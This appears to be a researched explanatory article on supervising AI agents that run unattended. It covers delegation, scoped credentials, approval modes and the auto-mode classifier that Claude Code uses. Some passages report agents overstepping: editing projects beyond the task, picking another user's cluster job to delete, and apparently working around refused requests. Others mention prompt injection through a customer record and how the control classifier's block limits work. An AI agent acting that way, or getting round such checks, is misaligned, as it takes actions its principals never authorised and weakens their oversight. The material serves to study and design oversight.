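# Overseeing AI agents that work unwatched: delegating, interrupting and restoring trust

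## Delegating work to an AI agent that nobody is watching

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Delegation means handing over a task, the authority to carry it out and some discretion over how to do it. Agents now work for minutes or hours at a time, sometimes overnight, while the principal does something else. Research on overseeing them borrows heavily from older work on autopilots, power stations and the management of employees, because engineers and economists faced many of the same problems long before language models existed.

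### From answering to acting

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe the traditional chatbot as conversational, in that the user asks or instructs and the model responds. With an agentic tool, the user hands over a multi-step task, and the system inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents without further help.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. The harness also gives the model its tools, enforces permissions, keeps records and can halt the run. To take an action, such as opening a customer's record, the model writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call. The harness checks the request against the permissions, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. A long task is a long series of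 these calls, each recorded in the log. The software developer Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, could account for nearly every second of a night's work by measuring the time between the request and result timestamps of each call.

People have less chance to catch an AI's mistakes when it acts than when it advises. If a chatbot wrongly advises that two customer records belong to the same person, whoever merges them may notice the error, but an agent with access to the database merges them itself. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) add that the number of actions an agent takes also makes oversight difficult. An agent produces a stream of small actions that matter little individually but whose combined effect can be severe, whereas older thinking about oversight assumed a system that stops at identifiable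 decisions, where a person can step in. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Checking every reply before it goes out would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she only looks over the general pattern once a month, she will miss the confidential result that went to a journalist.

### How common unattended agents have become

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to ChatGPT subscribers who pay $20 a month; they had previously required a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Introducing dots*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, calls them "always-on agents".

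The mass-market version of the unattended agent does more looking than acting on its own. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reviewed the help pages at launch and reported that the work Dots do unprompted between conversations is read-only. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one household example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

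Programmers have gone further. Holloran's *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026) describes a small computer that starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. Across eight software projects, the agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing automated checks and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when somebody accepts them, and Holloran reviews and merges them later. Blahunka's agents built eleven features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another agent, a "manager" session that wrote no code, approved each plan.

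These accounts come from enthusiasts describing their own set-ups, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. The larger-scale figures come from a vendor, OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work there, found that active users of its Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. A person running three agents is not watching all of them closely, even from the same desk. Participants in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has made possible for developers, describe a similar habit of running low-priority tasks in the background while they attend to the important ones.

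### The overnight job

In this invented example, the office manager of a small company gives an agent two tasks at 11 pm. It must merge 200 duplicate records in the customer database into the originals, and send 40 of the affected customers an email confirming their details. She then goes to bed, and the agent has until the office opens at 7 am to finish.

The company backed up the database before the job began, so it can undo any merge, but it cannot undo an email that has reached a customer's inbox. It can apologise or send a correction, but the customer may already have read the first message. An action whose effect the principal cannot undo is an irreversible action, and this job includes 40 of them and 200 reversible ones.

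The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Suppose the agent merges the records of a father and son who share a name and an address. That mistake alone is a nuisance, and the company can repair it from the backup. But if the agent then emails the father to confirm the son's phone number and order history, the company has disclosed one customer's details to another, which restoring the backup can't undo.

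### Before, during and after

The office manager can exercise control before the agent starts, while it works and after it has finished. Baum and colleagues call these phases specification, action and inspection.

Before the run, she sets limits and decides which actions need approval. She might give the agent access only to the customer table, or hold all 40 emails as drafts. But an approval rule she sets at 11 pm can trigger a permission prompt (a request for a person to allow one action) at 2 am, when nobody is there to answer it. Even when people are there, they tend to stop reading the prompts after seeing many of them.

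Oversight during the run consists of watching and interrupting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which signs of trouble have to reach the person in time, and the person has to notice them and judge how serious they are. None of this can happen while she is asleep, unless the harness can wake her with an alarm. Without one, her ability to intervene is of little use because she doesn't know that anything is wrong.

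The remaining option is to review and repair the work in the morning. Holloran does this, and it suits code because a pull request changes nothing until he accepts it, whereas an email takes effect once it is sent. Even when everything is reversible, late review creates another problem, because the agent may spend the night building on its own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures this effect using the histories of 140 real software projects. It gives coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. When agents started from verified code, the code they produced was nearly as easy to build on as the human developers' own, within 4 points for every model. When they started from unverified code, every model, including the strongest, failed far more often, because the agents built on earlier mistakes they could not see. The benchmark covers only code, but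 the same thing happens in the father and son example, where a wrong merge at midnight leads to a wrong email at three.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what happens to people's work when a machine takes over the direct handling of a process. The name for the new role is supervisory control, and it comes from an analogy with office life. A supervisor gives general directions, staff translate them into detailed actions, and staff report back in summary. In the account that Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited from a workshop of specialists, the supervisor of an automated system goes through five steps:

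1. Plan what the system should do, including any subgoals.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor its work and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene where the automatic control is going wrong.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps form loops that run at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring take moments. An intervention takes longer because the supervisor has to go back and give new instructions, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. An overnight job removes the fastest loop. The office manager can plan and instruct at 11 pm and learn at 7 am, but she has to include any correction she would have made at midnight in tonight's instructions or save it for the next job. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents in general, that supervision moves to before and after the run.

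Sheridan's scheme came out of work on aircraft and industrial plants, and it needs some adapting for AI agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and had each of them draw the process as a diagram. The resulting process has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (saving guidance that the developer keeps having to repeat, so that the agent can reuse it). Waiting and reviewing are separate stages, which they were not in Sheridan's scheme. However, the sessions lasted about 40 minutes, with the developer at the screen and thinking aloud, so they are good evidence of how people supervise agents in person but weaker evidence of how they supervise jobs that run unattended overnight.

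### What the principal cannot see

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, called the principal. The agent can be an employee, a lawyer or a piece of software. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent knows things about the work that the principal does not. A homeowner who hires a builder can see the finished wall but not the pipes behind it, and has reason to worry if the builder would gain by using cheaper pipes. The standard remedies are to specify which actions the agent may take, require reports, set constraints that make departures visible, and arrange payment so that the agent gains by doing what the principal wants.

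It is debatable how much of this applies to AI. Baum and colleagues accept the structure of the economic model but not its account of motive. They argue that an AI agent has no rival interests that a bonus could align, but that it may have picked up, or may drift into, dispositions the principal didn't intend. They also point out that the model leaves out a manager's ability to ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and get a useful answer, because the two share training and a working culture. The principal can't be sure that such a conversation has changed anything with an AI agent, so she has to write down reasons that she would leave unsaid with a colleague. The agent may need to be told, for example, not to discuss one customer's orders with another, which the office manager's assistant would already know.

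The gap in knowledge between principal and agent can open even when no agent misbehaves. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a scheduled job that started coding agents at night and wrote a report for the morning. One report described a quiet night and then listed twelve pieces of finished work that had failed to upload. No agent had started, because the program file had moved the day before. The job checked once a minute whether each agent was still running, so it logged an agent that failed in its first second as a one-minute session, and a faulty comparison then counted work that did not exist. Yuvanelis had insisted on a nightly report so that a missing one would reveal a failure. The same faulty line had appeared two nights earlier, on real runs, and had raised no suspicion. A report is one of the economists' remedies, but it helps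 only as far as the principal can check it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Sheridan's supervisor has to be able to step in when needed. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation weakens that ability. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think the human operator is unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, mainly handling rare and abnormal situations.

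Those situations call for skills that fade without use. In Bainbridge's terms, an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine run well is now an inexperienced one. Yet takeover, when a person resumes direct control, usually happens when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator just called in by an alarm must decide with very little information.

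The operator cannot simply watch more carefully, either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can signal problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

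Bainbridge was reasoning from studies of process plants and flight decks, and some of the argument applies only to that kind of work. Merging records, for example, doesn't take the manual skill that adjusting a valve does. The points about knowledge and attention transfer much better. If the office manager sat up to watch, she would see a merge or an email every two minutes on average, nearly all of them correct, and if the vigilance findings apply, her attention would be fading by half past eleven. After a year without merging records herself, she might also forget which families share an address. But she can stop the work more easily than a pilot can, because a half-finished database merge can sit until morning. Bainbridge noted that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the obvious course is to shut down automatically.

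### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that the agent will do the job, and reliance is acting on that belief by handing over the job without checking every step. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems rather than how trustworthy it is. Operators who doubt a sound system spend time checking it, and past a certain point do the work themselves. People can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 finding that relative novices may choose to use a computer algorithm for a task even when readily available evidence shows that they would be better and faster without it.

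How often people delegate to agents is a poor measure of how much they trust them, because people also work without agents for reasons that have little to do with trust. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The second group are in effect guarding against Bainbridge's problem.

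People can also rely on an agent more than they trust it. The office manager may have seen the agent merge records correctly many times and still have doubts about its emails. If she starts the whole job anyway because the customers expect to hear by morning, she relies on it equally for both tasks. Her doubts won't change what the agent does overnight unless, before she goes to bed, she limits what it may send.

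## Choosing the task and limiting the agent's authority

Before the office manager limits what the agent may send, she has to decide whether it should email customers at all. Merging records and writing to customers are different kinds of work, and she can delegate one, both or neither.

### Whether to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists eleven properties of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it, including how long it takes, what it costs and how much private background the agent needs. For an overnight job, the most important are criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects) and verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result).

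The merges are reversible, and a short script can check some of them, such as those where both records have the same email address and phone number. Sent emails are irreversible, but Tomašev and colleagues count a draft as reversible. The office manager can therefore keep most of the benefit of delegating the emails by having the agent draft them but not send them.

They also propose a rule called contract-first decomposition. The principal hands over a piece of work only if somebody can check its result precisely, and she splits up anything else until each piece can be checked this way. The office manager would give the agent the close matches and keep the pairs that share only a name and an address, such as the father and son. Some work can't be split like this. Tomašev and colleagues mention designing a compelling logo, where success is a matter of taste. Dividing that task wouldn't produce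 parts that a test could check. They also accept that for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, this preparation would take more effort than the task justifies.

Delegation in their sense also passes on authority and responsibility. If agent A gives work to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it. But as the chain grows, the person at the top can't be expected to audit the agent at the bottom. They propose a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

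It is hard to see how software could accept liability, since it has no money to pay damages. In practice, a company would have to accept liability for what the software does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and the judge disagreed. The office manager should assume that her company will be held responsible for all 40 emails, whether a person or the agent wrote them.

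*Intelligent AI Delegation* is an untested proposal. Much of it concerns markets in which agents bid for work and put up bonds, which a small office with one agent doesn't need. The task properties are useful without the markets, but nobody has yet shown that considering them helps people delegate better.

### Delegation regret

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) gives some evidence on which tasks people are uneasy about handing over. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can change files and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

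| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Participants trusted the agent least with the email and had by far the strongest wish to approve it, although submitting the wrong version of a graded assignment would have been worse. Pochampally and colleagues suggest this is because the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. In the assignment task, the agent only named a file, which the student could check before handing it in.

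All 20 students identified the missing confirmation step as a risk in the email task. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it went ahead without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text in case they wanted to add or remove something. Eight students had a milder reaction of the same kind when they found that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without mentioning it.

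This study is small and provides only weak evidence. The students came from one university, worked with invented documents and a test email account, and used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first, so they were partly reacting to that design. They all did the tasks in the same order. The email task also differed from the assignment check in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from, for example, the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The quality of the email may also have contributed to the regret. The students gave it the lowest rating for success, 3.70, when every other task scored at least 4.30, and some of them may have trusted the agent less because they didn't much like what it wrote.

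Even so, the student who had asked for the email to go out is a warning for anyone delegating overnight. People may want to check an action again before it happens, even if they have already authorised it. The office manager won't be there to do that at 2 am, so she has to work out at 11 pm what she would have decided.

### Stating the goal, the limits and the reasons

Baum and colleagues call the document she needs a normative agenda, by which they mean a written statement of the conditions on which she hands over the work. It has four kinds of content:

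- the purposes of the job, and which comes first if they conflict
- the boundaries of what the agent may do and use
- the considerations behind the job, meaning the values and commitments it should respect
- the triggers for stopping and handing the decision back to a person.

Most people would think to give an agent a goal and some limits, but they could more easily forget to give the reasons, which a colleague wouldn't need to be told.

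Baum and colleagues want them in writing before the agent starts, mainly because a series of actions can go wrong even when each one is justified. They imagine an agent that manages a research leader's diary and declines meetings that clash with earlier bookings. Each refusal has a good explanation, but students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. The leader, who cares deeply about supervising students, would be dismayed by the pattern. The agent needed to know about her commitment to her students, which she had never put into words, because a rule about individual meetings wouldn't have caught the problem.

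Rules also have exceptions that nobody thinks of in advance. An agent with permission to decline unsolicited requests from journalists might turn away one who is an old collaborator. The office manager's rule to merge any two records that share a name and an address has the same problem, because a father and son may share both. If she explains that the rule is meant to give each customer one accurate record, and that no customer should see another's details, the agent has grounds to stop before merging the father's and son's records, even though they fit the rule.

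She can't list all her reasons, and may not know some of them until the agent acts against one. Baum and colleagues accept this, so they ask only for the reasons she can state now and expect her to revise the document after inspecting each run, as the research leader would after seeing a week of refusals. If the document improves this way, the first version will be the worst, which is a good reason to make the first few jobs reversible.

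It is less certain that an agent will make good use of the reasons it is given. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on clearly presented moral examples but struggle to spot the morally relevant details in a noisy situation. An agent working in a customer database faces that kind of noise. They also say that an agenda achieves nothing unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it, so they want technical barriers as well, which hold however the agent interprets its instructions.

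### Narrowing what the agent can reach

The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. South and colleagues explain why stating the limits in the agent's instructions isn't enough. Terms like "sensitive data" are open to interpretation. An attacker can also plant text in a web page or document that the model mistakes for an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. In the overnight job, a customer could put such text in the notes field of their own record. If the database gives the agent access only to the customer table, the agent can't read other tables, even if it misinterprets its instructions or follows planted ones.

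South and colleagues distinguish between task scoping, which limits the jobs an agent may do, and resource scoping, which limits the files, data and tools it may use. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because an administrator can list the resources. A task like "tidy up the customer records" is much harder to define in terms a computer can enforce. South and colleagues therefore recommend using resource limits as the foundation and plain-language task instructions as a supplement.

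Formal permission rules are tedious to write, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft them. The user might write that the agent can use one project's folders but not the financial folders. The model turns this into formal rules, and the user checks them before they take effect. This check is the weak point because the user can miss a subtle translation error, especially in a long set of rules.

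The office manager has several ways to restrict the agent:

- **Narrow credentials.** Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to cover particular operations on particular data, such as read-only access to certain rows.
- **A sandbox.** This is an isolated environment from which the agent cannot affect anything outside. The office manager could have it merge records in a copy of the database, though she would then have to reconcile the copy with any orders that came in overnight.
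- **A spending cap.** South and colleagues warn against giving an agent a credit card number and asking it to stay within budget. It is safer to leave the card with a booking service that enforces the limit.
- **Expiry.** For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose access that starts when the task needs it and ends with the task.
- **Revocation.** This means cancelling a credential before it expires, which can also be a way to halt a run. Tomašev and colleagues propose doing it automatically when a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, which is useful if the only person who could do it by hand is asleep.

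Limits are easier to set when the principal knows what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable. If the limits are too tight, the agent can run into one at 1 am and the job sits unfinished until 7. Merging records from a list is predictable enough for tight limits to work. It is much harder to predict what access an agent will need for an open-ended task such as finding out why sales have fallen.

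Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a credential that lets an agent read documents and send email, which doesn't stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. The overnight job has the same combination, since the agent must read customers' details and write to customers. Limiting each tool separately won't prevent a disclosure, so the office manager also has to control which details go into the emails, for example by fixing their wording.

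### Authenticated delegation, step by step

Letting an agent log in as the user is the simplest way to give it access, but the service then can't tell the two apart, and the agent gets everything the user has. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, but the portal gives it the whole file, as it would a doctor, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that it didn't use all the information.

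Their alternative, authenticated delegation, lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's bookings from an airline, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is. OAuth suits overnight work because its designers meant access to continue after the user has gone offline. The process would run as follows:

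1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an ID token, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets an ID token of its own, which can describe the system and its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
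4. The agent presents these tokens when it asks a service, such as the customer database, to do something.
5. The service checks that the tokens are genuine and that they cover the request, and only then gives access. It can also record what the agent does.

The morning after, the office manager could see from the database's own records which changes the agent made and which a colleague made. But she may have to sign in separately for every service the agent uses, and the identity provider can track everything the agent does across them. Some limits also work only if the outside service enforces them. Most importantly, the tokens prove only that she gave the agent certain powers, not that it used them as she wanted.

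South and colleagues describe a design, parts of which remain unsettled. Later that year, a white paper from the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops OpenID Connect, still listed delegated authority and access control at scale among the open problems.

### When the agent passes work to other agents

An agent with 200 merges to do might split them evenly among four sub-agents, none of which needs access to email. Under the accepted principle of attenuation, authority should shrink each time an agent passes it on. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards in this area, reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who first gave it.

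Existing systems don't guarantee attenuation either. Under the usual method of exchanging one token for another, an agent can request and receive wider powers than an agent earlier in the chain held, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). *Bounded Agents* points out that keeping a record of the chain doesn't solve this, because a record shows who passed authority to whom but doesn't narrow that authority.

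Revocation can fail in a similar way. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the token exchange standard doesn't require a lasting link between the original token and the ones derived from it, so whether cancelling the original also cancels the others depends on how each company sets up its system. If the office manager revoked the agent's credential at midnight, the four sub-agents might keep merging until their own credentials expired. Giving the sub-agents' credentials a short expiry time limits the damage.

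Newer designs try to build these protections in. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires a sub-agent's token to be a narrower version of its parent's. To check a token, the system works back through the chain to the original, confirming that each step has a valid signature, was properly narrowed and has not been revoked. It never relies on an earlier check. In *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also revokes all its descendants and their keys. South and colleagues suggest having the second agent restate its permissions in precise terms, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, for either the user or the first agent to approve. If the user is asleep, the agent delegating the work would also be the one approving the permissions.

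The office manager can avoid all this by forbidding sub-agents. The agent has eight hours for 240 small actions, so it doesn't need help.

### Five roles for the user

She also has to decide how much the agent should involve her. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. The paper treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let one that can only do arithmetic run all night unsupervised. The paper describes five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user.

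| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans the work and stays in charge throughout |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over any part |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
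| Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

A sleeping user can't be an operator, a collaborator or a consultant. She can be an approver only if the agent can postpone the action until morning and work on something else. Otherwise she is an observer, although she isn't watching the agent. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors build up when nobody intervenes. They see a stronger case for such agents in a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

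Merging records in a database with a backup comes fairly close to that, but emailing customers does not. It makes sense for the office manager to be an observer for the merges and an approver for the emails, which would be held until she can review them at 7 am. This fits the Virginia Tech results, in which the same students wanted very different amounts of control over the same agent for different tasks.

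Feng and colleagues support their way of describing agents with worked examples, not experiments. Others have begun to use it for governance. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But making someone an approver doesn't ensure that they read what they approve, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem.

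### Inside its permissions, outside its task

Even a carefully restricted agent can do things its user didn't want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and altered the README, the document that introduces a project. Neither agent broke a rule, because each had permission to change more than its task required.

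People often grant agents too much access because opening a whole workspace is easier than listing the files a job will need. Narrower access would have protected the first interviewee's other projects. It would have done less to prevent the extra files, because an agent that writes software usually has to be able to create files. The user has to rule out extra files by saying what the job does not include.

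Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent while fixing a software fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between forbidding one action and forbidding a whole approach. For example, a user might want to stop an agent only from reading a password file, or from doing anything that needs the password. Users can make clear which they mean by writing down the reason for a prohibition, as Baum and colleagues advise.

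The study doesn't show how common such overreach is. Its examples come from interviews, and the researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its preset answers were too restrictive. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment. But 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% email or other personal information, and 56% administrator rights. The overnight job involves customers' personal details and email, so many of these practitioners might not have delegated it.

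People also don't necessarily write good rules when they get the chance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the users wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an automated model. The participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was running. The office manager can't postpone them, so her rules have to either allow or block each action.

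### Instructions for the overnight job

She might write the following at 11 pm:

> Merge the 200 duplicate customer records on tonight's list into their originals. Then write to the 40 customers marked on the list, asking them to confirm their details, and save each email as a draft. Finish by 7 am, but getting the merges right matters more than finishing. Merge two records only if the name, email address and phone number all match. A shared name and address is not enough, because relatives often share both. If you are unsure about a pair, leave it alone, don't draft an email about it, and put it on a list for me. The purpose is for each customer to have one accurate record. No customer should ever see another customer's details. If a step might cause that, don't take it, even if these instructions seem to allow it, and don't look for another way to get the same result. Change only the records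 on the list. If you notice mistakes elsewhere, note them but don't correct them. Stop altogether if you are unsure about more than 30 pairs, if the database gives an error you can't explain, or if you need access you don't have. Write down where you stopped and why.

The harness, the database and the email system would enforce a separate set of permissions.

| Item | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
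| Customer table | Reading and updating the listed duplicates and their originals | Deleting or exporting records, and opening any other table |
| Email | Saving up to 40 drafts, one for each marked customer, in a fixed format | Sending |
| Other tools | None | Web access, payments and sub-agents |
| Spending | Up to $20 in charges for running the model | Anything above that |
| Credential | The agent's own, valid from 11 pm to 7 am | Renewal by the agent |
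| Revocation | Automatic after three attempts at a blocked action | Restoring access without the office manager |

The figures of 30 pairs, $20 and three attempts are guesses that she can adjust after the first run. Some limits appear in both places on purpose. The instructions tell the agent to save drafts, and the email account can't send, so the agent can't email a customer even if it misunderstands or follows a planted instruction. The rule about doubtful pairs appears only in the instructions, because the database has no way to check whether two records belong to the same person. If the father and son also share a family email address and a landline, the agent may well merge them, and the office manager will have to catch the mistake when she reads the drafts.

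The drawback of this arrangement is that customers don't hear from the company until after 7 am, once she has read 40 emails. If the messages had to go out overnight, she could allow the agent to send a fixed text that asks customers to reply with their current phone number, without including the one on file. A wrong merge could still result in a puzzling email to someone, but the email wouldn't reveal anyone else's details.

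## Deciding which actions need approval first

The permissions in the office manager's table either allow an action or block it. She can also have the agent prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it, as she has done by holding the 40 emails as drafts. People who face a long run of permission prompts approve nearly all of them, including some that should alarm them, so instead of requiring approval for all 240 actions, she has to choose the few where her attention will do the most good.

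### Four ways to arrange approval

A person can approve every action, approve a plan before the work starts, or approve only certain kinds of action. They can also leave the decision to an action classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action. Claude Code offers all four options, which are described in Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

| Option | Setting in Claude Code | What the person decides | Effect on an overnight job |
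|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Manual mode | Most file edits, commands and network requests | Stops at the first prompt until morning |
| Approve a plan | Plan mode | The approach, before the agent changes anything | None, if she approves the plan before bed |
| Approve some actions | "Ask" rules | Only the kinds of action she has listed | Stops at the first listed action, unless the agent can set it aside |
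| Use a classifier | Auto mode | Nothing, unless the classifier keeps blocking the agent | Keeps running, but ends if too many blocks build up |

An approved plan gives little guidance on problems that the agent meets along the way, and a list of actions that need approval is only as good as the foresight of whoever wrote it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products on the market in April 2026 and found that 15 of them asked for approval while the agent was running. They compared ways of involving people by the effort each demands and the security it provides, and none did well on both. Approving each action looks secure because nothing sensitive happens without consent, but a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, each of which interrupts the user's other work.

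Wang and colleagues still think that people are indispensable, because instructions are imprecise and no model, however capable, can supply context that the user never wrote down. A model that checks another model may also be misled by the same planted text. In April they wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made a classifier the default for most Claude Code subscribers, though users can still add rules that override it.

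### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to permission prompts after seeing many routine ones. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People may be reading permission requests carefully even when they approve almost all of them, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more suggestive. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with a plan, which describes a whole approach, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. They may reject one because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, so the 39% rejection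 rate is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous step.

Many users had also turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Without a classifier, these users would probably have let the agent act unchecked.

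### How auto mode works

In auto mode, each action that the agent requests goes through up to five steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that a "deny" rule still blocks an action and an "ask" rule still brings up a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided.
2. Actions that can do little damage go ahead without a check. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where a person can review the changes later.
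3. A fast filter gives a yes or no to everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, a model considers it again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.
5. An allowed action runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

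After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, nobody can give that approval, so the harness ends the process, which would stop an overnight job partway through.

The default rules block four kinds of action: destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for instance by turning off logs), trusting code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic took its examples from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. The classifier would block that because it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised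 until the user confirms it.

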